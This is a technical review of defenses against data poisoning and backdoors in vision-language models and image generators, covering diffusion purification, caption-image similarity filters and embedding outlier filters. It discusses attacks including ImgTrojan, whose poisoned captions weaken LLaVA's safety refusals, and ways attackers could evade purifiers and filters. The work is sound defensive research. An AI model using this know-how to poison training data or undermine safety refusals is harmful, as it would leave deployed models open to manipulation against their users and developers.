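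ZIP's results depend heavily on the kind of picture. Rong and colleagues do not explain why, but the content of the datasets suggests a reason. ScienceQA and IconQA contain many maps, charts and drawings, where a solid dark square is not unusual and a restoring model may well rebuild it. In a satellite image or a street scene, a small gray smudge is easier to replace with the surrounding texture. The results also depend on the fine-tuned model. On the Flickr30k photographs, the attack still succeeded 34% of the time against InternVL2.5, compared with 6.60% against LLaVA-1.5. *BDFirewall* attributes ZIP's failures to its treating every picture the same way, whatever the trigger.

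The caption score on Flickr30k fell by almost half. Captions of everyday photographs often mention colors, and a model that restores a gray picture has to guess them. A developer who wanted good captions could hardly accept this drop, even though the backdoor almost never worked. The low attack success also doesn't show that the captions of triggered pictures became correct. Neither paper reports how often the model answered correctly when given a purified picture with a trigger.

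Both sets of results come from researchers who wanted their own method to do better. Neither paper describes adjusting the purifier's noise or blur for vision-language models, and the purifier's developers might have found better settings. A third test comes from an attack paper, *BadToken* (2025), whose researchers also had an interest in the defense failing. They put a backdoor into LLaVA that changes particular words in a caption, such as "dogs" to "cats". ZIP weakened the attack but did not remove it. Patches in particular remained recognizable after purification, which fits the ScienceQA result.

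### Denoising data for image generators

Researchers have tested diffusion purification more thoroughly on poisoned data for image generators. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* compares several defenses against six poisons that keep textual inversion from teaching a generator a new object. The score below uses DINOv2, an image-recognition network, to measure how similar the generated pictures are to clean pictures of the object.

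| Defense | Clean training pictures | Poisoned pictures, average of six poisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Regeneration | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Regeneration and PDMPure both add noise to an image and remove it with a diffusion model, and both performed worse than simple JPEG compression. Regeneration preserved the content of clean pictures but left most of the damage from the poison. PDMPure scored almost the same with or without poison, but it removed so much of the object that clean pictures became nearly as useless as poisoned ones.

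The comparison may understate how well diffusion would defend vision-language models. Most of these poisons were designed to disrupt a diffusion model's noise prediction, and the study ran Regeneration with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same generator it was trying to protect, so the purifier was itself vulnerable to the poison. Shadowcast computes its perturbations against a vision encoder, so a diffusion model might remove them more easily.

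The study also found that the poison acts mainly at low and middle noise levels. Its defense, Safe-Zone Training, compresses the pictures, trains the generator only at higher noise levels, and ignores errors outside the object. With this defense, poisoned pictures gave the same score as clean pictures did without it. Vision-language models don't learn by removing noise, so a developer can't directly copy the step of training only at higher noise levels.

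### Guarantees and clean-label poison

Denoising has worked best against clean-label poisoning of image classifiers. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, added noise to every training image, denoised it with a ready-made diffusion model, and then trained as usual. On CIFAR-10, they let the attacker alter up to 1% of the training images by as much as 16 gray levels, twice Shadowcast's limit.

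Light denoising reduced the success rate of the *Poison Frogs!* feature-collision attack from 68.8% to 0%, while accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 93.3%. The success rate of Bullseye Polytope, a stronger attack on the features, fell from 100% to 0%. In both cases the developer was fine-tuning an existing network, as in visual instruction tuning.

The defense reduced accuracy more when the developer trained a network from scratch. It cut the success rate of Witches' Brew, an attack that matches training gradients, from 65% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. With one type of limit on the perturbation, light denoising raised the success rate of a backdoor called Sleeper Agent from 40.5% to 66.5%. More noise brought this down to 19.5%, but accuracy was only 71.8%.

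Hong and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. The defender trains many models, each on a freshly noised and denoised copy of the dataset, and lets them vote on a test picture. If a share p of the models agree, no attacker could have changed the result with a total perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ² = (1 − α)/α measures the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds with high statistical confidence and covers attacks on particular test pictures, but not backdoors, whose trigger also changes the test picture.

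For a vision-language model, this guarantee is far too small to be useful. Even with σ = 1 (very heavy noise) and 99.9% of the models in agreement, R is only about 3.1. With color values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in one 336 × 336 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 18. Shadowcast needs dozens of such pictures, and the guarantee would have to cover them all together. The guarantee would also require thousands of training runs. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small classifiers at 15 seconds each, but no one could train that many models with 7 billion parameters.

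In practice, a single training run on denoised data stopped attacks much larger than the guarantee covers. Hong and colleagues take this to mean either that their analysis is too conservative or that current attacks are weaker than they could be. The attacks they tested were not designed to survive denoising.

An attacker could try to prepare for the purifier by computing the perturbation through it, as Xu and colleagues did for JPEG. Nie and colleagues showed how to do this without running out of memory when attacking images given to an already trained classifier. Their attack reduced accuracy with DiffPure from 89.02% to 70.64% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, one classifier's accuracy fell from 67.79% to 40.93%. DiffPure still did better than the earlier defenses in these comparisons, but an attacker who knew about it could cause many errors. Neither paper tests this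 attack with poisoned training data.

None of these studies tests diffusion purification on Shadowcast or a similar clean-label attack on a vision-language model. The classifier results are encouraging because *Poison Frogs!* uses the same kind of feature collision, but each classifier attack targeted a single test picture, whose true class had thousands of clean training examples. Shadowcast changes the answer for a whole concept, and the clean data may contain few pictures of it. Denoising also leaves the poisoned texts in place, so it would not stop the kind of memorization Ho and colleagues describe.

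## Checking whether image and caption match: the ImgTrojan test

Image purification can't help when the poison is in the caption. People who assemble training data from the web already score how well each caption matches its image and remove the pairs with low scores. This can also catch poison, because many attackers pair images with unrelated captions.

### Scoring a pair

The filter usually compares CLIP embeddings. For a picture with embedding u and a text with embedding v, the score is the cosine of the angle between them,

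s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and the filter keeps the pair only if s is at least some threshold τ. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *ImgTrojan*, use the common threshold of 0.3. The scores in this table are made up to illustrate the rule.

| Picture | Text | Score | Decision at τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fuel light | "A low-fuel warning light on a dashboard" | 0.33 | Keep |
| Low-fuel light | "Backdoor Attack!" | 0.18 | Drop |
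| Low-fuel light | "Yes" (a correct answer to "Is a warning light on?") | 0.20 | Drop |

The last row is a false alarm. This filter suits captions better than visual instruction data, where a correct answer may be a single word. For such data, a developer can score the question and answer together, or drop a fixed share of the lowest-scoring pairs instead of using a fixed threshold. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so the developer would have to split a long answer and score each piece.

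Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with a CLIP-score filter. The filter removed about 5% of the clean examples and caught more than 93% of the poisoned ones in five of eight attacks on image-text pretraining and retrieval. Of nine attacks on the fine-tuning of vision-language models, it worked well against only the VL-Trojan backdoor attack. It caught 97% of the poisoned examples from that attack, and training on the filtered data cut the attack's success rate by 96 percentage points. It caught at most 13% in each of the other eight attacks, and none of the Shadowcast examples.

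A more careful check for mismatches didn't help much. VDC, which uses a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies between image and text, caught 14% of the Shadowcast poison but also discarded 23% of the clean data.

### ImgTrojan under the filter

Tao and colleagues attacked the safety training of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 9,198 pictures with detailed descriptions, after replacing up to 92 of the descriptions with a text meant to undermine the model's refusals. They did not alter the pictures, so purification has nothing to remove. An attacker who later uploads a picture whose description was replaced can get the model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

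The ImgTrojan test used two poisoned texts, labelled A and B in the table. ChatGPT judged whether each answer was harmful, and it agreed with human judgment on 91% of a sample.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Attack success, text A | Attack success, text B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Clean descriptions only | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 1 poisoned example | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| 92 poisoned examples | 83.5% | 28.1% |
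| 92 poisoned examples, then 10,000 clean ones | 20.3% | 39.6% |

One poisoned example among about 10,000 raised attack success by 51.2 percentage points with text A but had no effect with text B, so the danger depends heavily on the wording. The 60% figure is also based on a single poisoned picture. But if one example can be enough, even a very good filter may not prevent an attack. Tao and colleagues calculate that a filter with a 99% chance of catching each poisoned example would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing at least one of 100.

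For the similarity test, Tao and colleagues kept each picture's original description and added the poisoned text to it. The CLIP score fell by only 0.028 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.038. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 23% of the pairs would have matched better after poisoning. 78% of the poisoned pairs scored above 0.3. The paper plots the scores of the original pairs but doesn't give the share that passed, so it is hard to tell whether the filter rejected poisoned pairs more often than clean ones.

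Tao and colleagues conclude that ImgTrojan can easily pass the filter, but they tested a weak version of the attack. It succeeded 17.1% of the time with text A and 3.7% with text B, compared with 83.5% and 28.1% when the poisoned text replaced the description entirely. A text that never mentions the picture should score much lower, so the filter might well have caught that stronger version. Another arrangement of description and poisoned text succeeded 48.6% and 22.0% of the time. The paper reports no filter scores for either of these stronger versions.

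ImgTrojan also tests a filter that reads only the text. The filter uses a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, on the assumption that toxic text will score low.

| Text | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | −2.55 | 7.73 |
| Description with text A | −4.10 | 0.11 |
| Description with text B | −2.96 | 1.54 |

The ranges overlap, so no cutoff removes all the poison and keeps every clean example. A cutoff just above 1.54 would remove all the poison, along with any ordinary descriptions that score that low. The extremes don't show how many do, since one strange description could account for the −2.55. If nearly all the others score above 2, this is a useful filter.

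### More training on clean data

A developer who suspects that some poison got through might continue training on data known to be clean. When Tao and colleagues did this with 10,000 examples from LLaVA's own instruction data, attack success for text A fell from 83.5% to 20.3%, slightly below the 21.6% for a LLaVA-1.5 that had not been trained on the poison. This suggests that the attack is not hard to erase for text A, contrary to what Tao and colleagues concluded.

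Text B's success rate did rise, from 28.1% to 39.6%. When the attacker made the harmful request directly, without first asking for a description of the picture, success rose from 0.4% to 28.4%. Tao and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the model more conversational and less likely to refuse. If they are right, the extra training weakened refusals in general and would have done the same to an unpoisoned model. They don't report testing this by giving an unpoisoned model the same training.

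The repair also lowered BLEU, a score for how closely the model's descriptions match the reference texts, from 6.77 to 2.36 for the model poisoned with text A. LLaVA-1.5 scored 1.87 before any fine-tuning, so the extra training seems to have erased most of what the model had learned from the descriptions, along with the poison. Clean examples of the developer's own task might do less damage.

The results here also depend on which model judges the answers. For the original LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, flagged harmful answers to 0.9% of requests, compared with 21.6% for ChatGPT. Llama Guard's rate was 80.0% for the attack with one example of text A and 44.6% for the attack with 92 examples, whereas ChatGPT rated the second attack as more successful. ChatGPT may have misclassified some harmless answers as harmful, in which case the remaining 20.3% could mostly reflect such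 errors. Tao and colleagues give no Llama Guard figure for the model after clean training.

To find where the association forms, they trained one part of the model at a time on data with 92 poisoned examples.

| Part trained | Attack success, text A | Attack success, text B |
|---|---|---|
| Connector only | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| First 4 layers of the language model | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Middle 4 layers | 65.2% | 62.7% |
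| Last 4 layers | 44.9% | 31.6% |

The model hardly learned the attack when only the connector was trained, so the effect is mainly in the language model, especially its middle and later layers. Inspecting the vision encoder would not find it. Training fewer layers is not in itself a defense. With text B, training only the middle four layers gave more than twice the success rate of the usual training, which updates the connector and all the language model's layers.

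### When the caption is true

Similarity filtering has less mismatch to detect when the attacker leaves a correct text in place. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which hides logos in the training pictures of image generators, found that the logos barely changed the CLIP score. Shadowcast's feature collision differs because the picture and its text match for a person but perhaps not for the encoder under attack.

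Take a poisoned picture of a fuel light, with embedding u_p, and the engine-light picture it imitates, with embedding u_o. Let v be the embedding of the text about the fuel light, and scale all three to length 1. The scores of the two pictures with this text then differ by

|u_p · v − u_o · v| = |(u_p − u_o) · v| ≤ ‖u_p − u_o‖.

The more closely the poisoned picture's features match those of an engine light, the closer its score with a text about a fuel light must be to the score an engine light would get with that text. That score should be lower than an unaltered fuel light's, but the drop may be small. If a clean fuel light scores 0.32 with its text and an engine light scores 0.28 with the same text, poisoning can lower the score by about 0.04, and many ordinary pairs score 0.28. The difference may be even smaller for the two politicians.

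The attack also targets different features from those the CLIP score uses. LLaVA-1.5 takes a separate vector for each image patch from the encoder's second-to-last layer, while the CLIP score uses a single summary vector from the end of the network. A collision in the patch features should usually bring the summary vectors close together too, but the attack doesn't require this.

The perturbation may have no effect in a different encoder, in which case the pair looks normal. Li and colleagues scored pairs with a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a larger one. The median score of their Shadowcast examples was lower than that of clean pairs by about half the interquartile range of the clean scores (the width of their middle half). But a cutoff that discarded 5% of the clean pairs removed only 2% of the poisoned ones. This pattern could arise because the perturbation partly carries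 over between encoders or because the poisoned and clean pairs differ in subject matter.

*Nightshade* (2023) gives a clearer comparison, though for image generators. Its poisoned images also appear to a person to match their captions, but their features resemble another concept. A similarity filter that wrongly flagged 10% of clean pairs caught 89% of examples with plainly false captions but only 47% of the Nightshade examples. Removing the Nightshade examples it caught lowered the attack's success by less than 4%. The paper attributes the low detection rate to the perturbation transferring poorly to the scoring model, whose encoder learned a different task. It suggests that a scoring model customized to respond to the perturbation might catch more, but leaves this for future work.

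Replacing the captions with new ones from a captioning model didn't help either. The new captions often named the concept that a person would see in the image, so they were as useful to the attacker as the old ones.

### Two checks that follow from the collision

If the attacked encoder and another encoder see a poisoned picture differently, a defender could look for the disagreement. Let r_A be a pair's similarity rank within the dataset according to the model's own encoder, from 0 for the worst match to 1 for the best, and r_B its rank according to an unrelated encoder. The suspicious pairs are those with a large

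D = r_B − r_A.

Ranks are safer than raw scores here because different encoders use different ranges. The defender could also compress each picture slightly and measure how its score changes in the model's own encoder,

Δ = s_A(J(x), t) − s_A(x, t),

where J(x) is the compressed picture and t is its text. If compression damages the perturbation, the features move back toward the fuel light and the score rises. A clean picture's score should barely move.

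No one appears to have published a test of either check on training data for vision-language models, so both are inferences from how the attack works. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) lists consistency checks across several encoders as a possible defense for finished models but doesn't test them. The closest experiments, on altered pictures that users send to a finished model, had mixed results.

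*MirrorCheck* (2024) generates a new picture from the model's caption and compares it with the original, using several randomly chosen encoders. In one test with ten encoders, the similarity was 0.67 for ordinary pictures, and 0.44 and 0.37 for pictures altered by two attacks. The method works because the attacked model's caption is false. Shadowcast's captions are true, so an encoder that the perturbation doesn't fool would give a high similarity score. Averaging over many encoders would then hide the low score from one that is fooled.

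The closest precedent for the compression check is *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), which compares a picture with the user's request before and after denoising. The similarity consistently fell for adversarial pictures paired with harmful requests and changed less for clean pictures. It fell because the adversarial pictures had moved toward the harmful text. Shadowcast moves a picture away from its text, so the similarity should rise instead. But *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) compared image embeddings before and after six transformations, and the results for clean and attacked pictures overlapped too much to separate them.

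Shadowcast gives reason to doubt this check, because its attack still worked in three of four tasks after JPEG compression. In those tasks the features must have stayed fairly close to the wrong concept, so the score may hardly have moved. The perturbations that Xu and colleagues designed to withstand compression should be even harder to detect this way. Disagreement between encoders has a similar weakness, since poison made with one vision-language model's encoder often worked on another model. If the perturbation works on both encoders, both scores fall and D stays small.

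To evade both checks, an attacker would need a perturbation that fools two encoders and survives compression within the same limit on pixel changes. That might weaken the attack considerably. When Li and colleagues altered the images from MP-Nav, an attack related to Shadowcast, to evade their own filter, the attack's success rate without any defense fell from 94% to 4%.

The disagreement check is also limited because it needs a text encoder that matches the model's own vision encoder. Some vision encoders have none, or no longer match theirs after further training. The defender could then compare images with each other instead, for instance by checking whether two encoders give an image the same neighbors. But the choice of encoder can matter a great deal. TraceGuard, which relies on neighbors, caught all the Shadowcast poison with three of the encoders that Li and colleagues tried, but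 only 2% and 3% with the other two.

### Earlier defenses for CLIP

Researchers developed related ideas in 2023 to protect CLIP itself during pretraining. CLIP's contrastive training pulls the embeddings of each picture and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pictures and captions apart. An attacker can exploit this by giving pictures false captions, which CLIP then learns to associate with them.

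*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced RoCLIP, which breaks the association by matching pictures with the most similar captions from elsewhere in the data instead of their own. The paper also tried a plain similarity filter, and the two settings that discarded the fewest clean pairs still produced poisoned models. SafeCLIP, from *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), makes one cautious pass over all the pairs and afterwards applies the CLIP loss only to those with high similarity. The paper reports that this cut the success of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%. *CleanCLIP* (2023) repairs a model that is already poisoned by fine-tuning it on clean pairs with the loss

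L = λ₁ · L_CLIP + λ₂ · L_SS.

L_CLIP is the usual contrastive loss. L_SS compares each picture and each text with an altered copy of itself, so that the model learns about each without relying on the link between a trigger and a caption. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes a later method that reassigns captions by comparing finer details of picture and text, which takes more computation.

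These defenses did much worse when Li and colleagues reran them on datasets of about 100,000 pairs. SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of one targeted attack by only 12.5 percentage points and lowered performance on clean data by 77 points. RoCLIP reduced the success rate of the BadCLIP++ backdoor by 85 points but had no effect on its predecessor, BadCLIP. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and these defenses may work poorly on small datasets.

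Even the best of these results wouldn't carry over directly to visual instruction tuning. SafeCLIP relies on poisoned pairs having low similarity, but Shadowcast's pairs mostly don't, because their captions are true. RoCLIP swaps captions between images, which makes sense for "a dog on a beach", but an answer to a specific question about one picture is usually wrong for another. Instruction tuning also has no contrastive loss to restrict, since it only makes the answer tokens more probable. CleanCLIP would have nothing to repair, because a model poisoned by Shadowcast still has its original, clean vision encoder.

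## Embedding outlier filters against poisoned preference data

An outlier filter compares each image with the rest of the dataset, whereas a similarity filter judges one image and its text at a time. It removes images whose embeddings have no close neighbors, on the theory that poison looks unusual. Jian and Yang tried three outlier filters on DPOison-VL, their attack on preference data. One did about as well as removing examples at random, and the other two did far worse.

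### Training on a better and a worse answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a kind of fine-tuning that developers use, for instance, to stop a model from describing objects that aren't in the picture. The developer keeps a frozen copy π_ref of the starting model. For an example z with image I, question x, better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻, the developer computes

m(z) = log [π(y⁺ | I, x) / π_ref(y⁺ | I, x)] − log [π(y⁻ | I, x) / π_ref(y⁻ | I, x)],

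where π is the model in training. The quantity m measures how far training has shifted the model toward the better answer. The loss is

L(z) = −log σ(β · m(z)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a constant, 0.1 in these experiments. At the start, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. By the time m reaches 10, the loss has fallen to 0.31.

Jian and Yang's clean dataset has 12,283 examples on 5,392 images. About 5,200 of them compare two descriptions of an image, and the rest concern yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in it. Jian and Yang added poisoned examples for one of three tasks at a time and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B with LoRA. Every poisoned example ranks its answers correctly, for example by placing "blue" above "red" for a blue car.

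| Pictures in the poisoned examples | What the attacker wants | Poison rate | Attack success, DPOison-VL | Attack success, feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump called "Joe Biden" | 2% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Blue cars | Red cars called blue | 5% | 66.5% | 1.8% |
| Green traffic lights | Red lights called green | 2% | 98.0% | 2.2% |

An ordinary picture of a blue car, with "blue" as the better answer, should not teach a model to call red cars blue. It can do so after small changes to its pixels because every example updates the same weights. Let T be the model's average preference for "red" over "blue" on pictures of red cars, and let g_t be the gradient of T with respect to the weights. A training step of size η on a poisoned example with loss gradient g_p changes T by about

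ΔT ≈ −η ⟨g_t, g_p⟩.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step weakens the correct preference. Because g_p depends on the image as well as the text, an attacker who has the model's weights can look for pixel changes that bring g_p closer to g_t. Jian and Yang limited these changes to 8 gray levels, as in Shadowcast.

This attack depends on the altered pixels. When random noise of the same maximum size replaced the computed changes, the attack succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. Jian and Yang also trained three other models on the same selected examples with unaltered pictures, and those models gave the attacker's answer at most 0.5% of the time. When the pictures were altered for Qwen3-VL-2B, the rates on the three models were 12.5% to 59.0%. This comparison rules out the poisoned texts alone as the cause of the false answers, so a defense that destroyed the perturbation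 would leave a harmless example. The Shadowcast experiments did not include such a comparison.

Feature collision did badly in the same tests. Jian and Yang suggest this is because answers in preference data carry finer distinctions than the class labels the method was first developed for. That can't be the whole explanation, since feature collision worked in Shadowcast, which also used free-form text. The two studies used different models and training methods, and Jian and Yang had an interest in their own attack doing better.

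Ordinary tests would not reveal the attack. The poisoned models still answered correctly on 86.0% to 97.8% of pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights. On the traffic-light task, the scores on VizWiz and GQA changed by at most 0.7 points. With 8% poison, the effect also lasted through five passes of training over the data, with a moderate decline only for the cars.

### Compressed and cropped preference images

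Jian and Yang replaced each poisoned picture with a randomly resized or cropped version and trained as before. Attack success for the politicians still reached about 90% with 3% poison. For the traffic lights, it was similarly high with 4% poison, compared with 98.0% at 2% without a defense. Cropping may therefore have forced the attacker to supply up to twice as many poisoned examples for that task. Jian and Yang plot the results for cars but give no figures.

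The effectiveness of JPEG compression depended more on the task. The attack on the politicians remained strong at moderate poison rates, and the traffic-light attack needed more poison but still often succeeded. Compression worked best against the car attack, whose success stayed limited even at the higher poison rates tested, up to 8%. Jian and Yang infer that the car perturbations relied more on patterns that JPEG removes. The car attack was also the weakest before compression, so its success rate had less room to fall. As in the Shadowcast tests, the JPEG quality setting is not reported, and nobody has reported what happens if the attacker accounts for compression when computing the perturbations.

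Both tests have an odd design, because Jian and Yang transformed only the poisoned pictures. A defender who knew which pictures those were would delete them. One who didn't would have to compress or crop all the images, including the 5,392 clean ones. The attack success rates may carry over fairly well to that situation, since the poisoned pictures would be the same. The reported stability in clean accuracy would not, because Jian and Yang never trained on a dataset whose clean pictures had also lost detail.

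### Three measures of isolation

The outlier filters all start from distances between embeddings. The simplest score for an image q is its k-distance, k-dist(q), which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. A large value means q lies in a sparse region. Harmless images of rare subjects also get high scores.

The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing q with its own neighbors:

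SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σₒ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o),

where o runs over the k nearest neighbors of q. A score near 1 means that q is about as crowded as the images around it, and a higher score means that it is more isolated than they are.

A ratio of distances is not yet a ratio of densities. If the data locally fill m dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows like rᵐ, so a distance ratio of 1.2 corresponds to a density ratio of 1.2ᵐ. The dimensionality-aware outlier score (DAO) therefore estimates m around each neighbor and uses it as an exponent:

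DAO(q) = (1/k) · Σₒ [k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)]^LID(o).

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the limit of r · F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero, where F(r) is the share of the data within distance r. If F(r) = c · rᵐ, the LID is exactly m. An image with a distance ratio of 1.2 gets a SLOF score of 1.2 whatever the LID, but its DAO score is 2.5 where the LID is 5 and 38 where it is 20. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) found that DAO significantly outperformed k-distance, SLOF and the original local outlier factor across more than 800 datasets. K-distance, SLOF and DAO don't need clean reference data or any information about the attack.

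### Recall below chance

Jian and Yang computed the scores with two frozen CLIP encoders and only on the car and traffic-light tasks. The table gives recall averaged over both tasks when the defender removes the 5% or 10% of the data with the highest scores.

| Encoder | Filter | Recall, 5% removed | Recall, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random removal | 5.00% | 10.00% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | k-distance | 0.00% | 0.33% |
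| CLIP ViT-B/32 | DAO | 0.16% | 0.81% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | SLOF | 3.50% | 8.46% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | k-distance | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DAO | 0.33% | 0.98% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | SLOF | 4.88% | 12.93% |

Jian and Yang don't state the poison rate or the value of k for this test, but the percentages fit 615 poisoned examples per task, or 5% of the size of the clean set. On that assumption, removing 10% of the data by k-distance would discard about 1,288 clean examples and 2 poisoned ones. The poisoned share of the remaining data would rise from 4.8% to 5.3%, so a developer would be better off not filtering. SLOF, which has the best result in the table at 12.93%, would leave about 535 poisoned examples. They did not train a model on the filtered data, but on the traffic-light task about 246 poisoned examples had been enough for a success rate of 98.0%.

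If poisoned and clean pictures had the same spread of k-distances, removing the sparsest tenth of the data would catch a tenth of the poison. A recall of 0.33% means that poisoned pictures almost never lie in the sparsest regions and tend to have closer neighbors than clean pictures do. SLOF does better because it compares each picture with the pictures around it. If a poisoned picture sits in a dense group of similar ones, its SLOF ratio is close to 1, so it looks about as suspicious as the average picture.

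DAO's low recall is harder to explain. The data may have fewer local dimensions around the poison than around most clean pictures. The exponent would then push clean pictures with the same distance ratio to the top of the list.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of five criteria for separating clean from poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Several of the criteria did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

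The table doesn't show that reversing the filter to remove the densest examples would work. If the poison avoided only the sparsest tenth of the data and spread evenly over the rest, removing the densest tenth would catch just 11% of it. A reversed filter would also delete the most common subjects in the clean data, and the defender would have to know in advance whether to remove the densest or the sparsest examples.

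### Repeated images or a narrow subject

Jian and Yang do not investigate why the poisoned examples have such close neighbors. Their selection procedure allowed several poisoned examples to use the same picture, so near-copies could be one cause, but they are unlikely to be the main one. The clean data average 2.3 examples per picture. The 615 poisoned examples came from 232 pictures of cars or 248 of traffic lights, so they average 2.5 to 2.7 per picture if every picture was used. The average is higher if the selection favored some pictures, but there were only about 4.6 candidates per picture to choose from. A few copies also hardly affect the score when k is 16 or more, because the k-th neighbor then has to be a different picture.

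The narrow subject matter is a more likely cause, though this too is an inference. The poisoned pictures in a task all show blue cars or all show green traffic lights, while the clean pictures cover many kinds of everyday scenes. An encoder should place several hundred pictures of traffic lights close together. The filter would then be measuring how common the subject is in the dataset rather than detecting the perturbation. Scoring the same pictures without their perturbations would settle the matter, but Jian and Yang don't report doing so.

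An older experiment on image classifiers supports this explanation. *Witches' Brew* (2020) introduced the gradient-matching attack that DPOison-VL adapts, and tested an outlier filter against it on CIFAR-10. Removing 10% of the images caught 248 poisoned ones, compared with 200 for random removal. Removing 20% caught 467, compared with 400. The first filter removed 500 images, which is 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, so it seems to have compared poisoned images with clean images of the same subject. With the subject held constant, recall was slightly above chance instead of far below it, so gradient matching alone doesn't seem to move images into dense regions.

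### Why the same scores worked on CLIP's training data

Outlier scores have detected poisoned data very well elsewhere. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the web, some of them poisoned, then looked for outliers in each trained model's embeddings. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the outlier score SLOF reached an AUC of at least 97% against all ten attacks they tried.

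Filtering also stopped most of the attacks. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest. The success rate of a small patch trigger fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. The highest remaining success rate was 15.0%, down from 74.7%, for an attack that combined three triggers with different targets. Clean accuracy fell only slightly because many of the discarded pairs were useless for training, such as placeholder images with the text "this image is no longer available."

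An important difference from DPOison-VL is that Huang and colleagues' encoder had been trained on the poisoned data. That training made it encode the trigger as a strong feature and place triggered pictures in a region of their own. Jian and Yang used CLIP encoders that had never seen the poisoned data, and these probably still represent a slightly altered traffic light as a traffic light. A developer with 12,283 examples can't easily copy Huang and colleagues' approach, because that is far too little data to train a useful CLIP model from scratch.

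The amount of poison also differs. Huang and colleagues mostly used poison rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, and they looked for neighbors in random batches of 2,048 examples with k = 16. At 0.01%, an average batch contains 0.2 poisoned images, so the neighbors of a poisoned image are nearly always clean. They also varied the rate for the patch trigger. The second column below is calculated from the batch size, and the other figures are AUC.

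| Poison rate | Poisoned images per batch | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75% | 99.86% | 99.86% |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 5% | 102 | 100.00% | 99.87% | 99.66% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39% | 63.00% | 64.88% |
| 10%, k = 256 | 205 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

At a 10% poison rate, a poisoned image can have 16 poisoned neighbors and look normal among them. Raising k to 256 restores detection because a batch contains only about 205 poisoned images, so some of the 256 neighbors must be clean. A larger k might also help against DPOison-VL. But at a 5% poison rate, detection was nearly perfect with k = 16, even though a batch then holds about 102 poisoned images, enough to supply 16 poisoned neighbors. A high poison rate alone therefore doesn't explain Jian and Yang's result, since their rate was probably also 5%.

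A large group of near-copies can also look isolated if few of them land in the same batch. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes in the original dataset, all with the same caption. An average batch contains fewer than one of them, and they ranked among the strongest outliers. The cakes seem to have acted as an accidental backdoor. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger pattern from their trained model, and adding it to ImageNet pictures produced the cake caption 92% of the time.

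The type of poison also matters. Most of Huang and colleagues' attacks combined a trigger with a false caption, but in their clean-label test they added the patch only to pictures whose captions already named the target. In that test, SLOF's AUC was 97% with ResNet-50 but only 71% with a vision transformer, the type of encoder that Jian and Yang used. The attack succeeded only 19% of the time on the transformer, so the 71% may understate how well SLOF detects attacks that work.

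Huang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who controlled the training run and penalized high SLOF scores for poisoned images. SLOF still detected these images perfectly. An attacker who can only contribute data lacks that control. DPOison-VL evaded embedding outlier filters without being designed to, but neither study tests a data-only attack designed to evade them.

### Other attacks and other encoders

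Li and colleagues ran a baseline called Det-CLIP, apparently Huang and colleagues' detector, on their 19 attacks. It caught 7.4% of the poison on average and removed 3.8% of the clean data. Even on a patch backdoor, it did no better than chance, catching 4.8% of the poison and discarding 4.95% of the clean examples. Li and colleagues used frozen encoders for their own filter, and if they did the same for Det-CLIP, the poison could not have formed a separate region.

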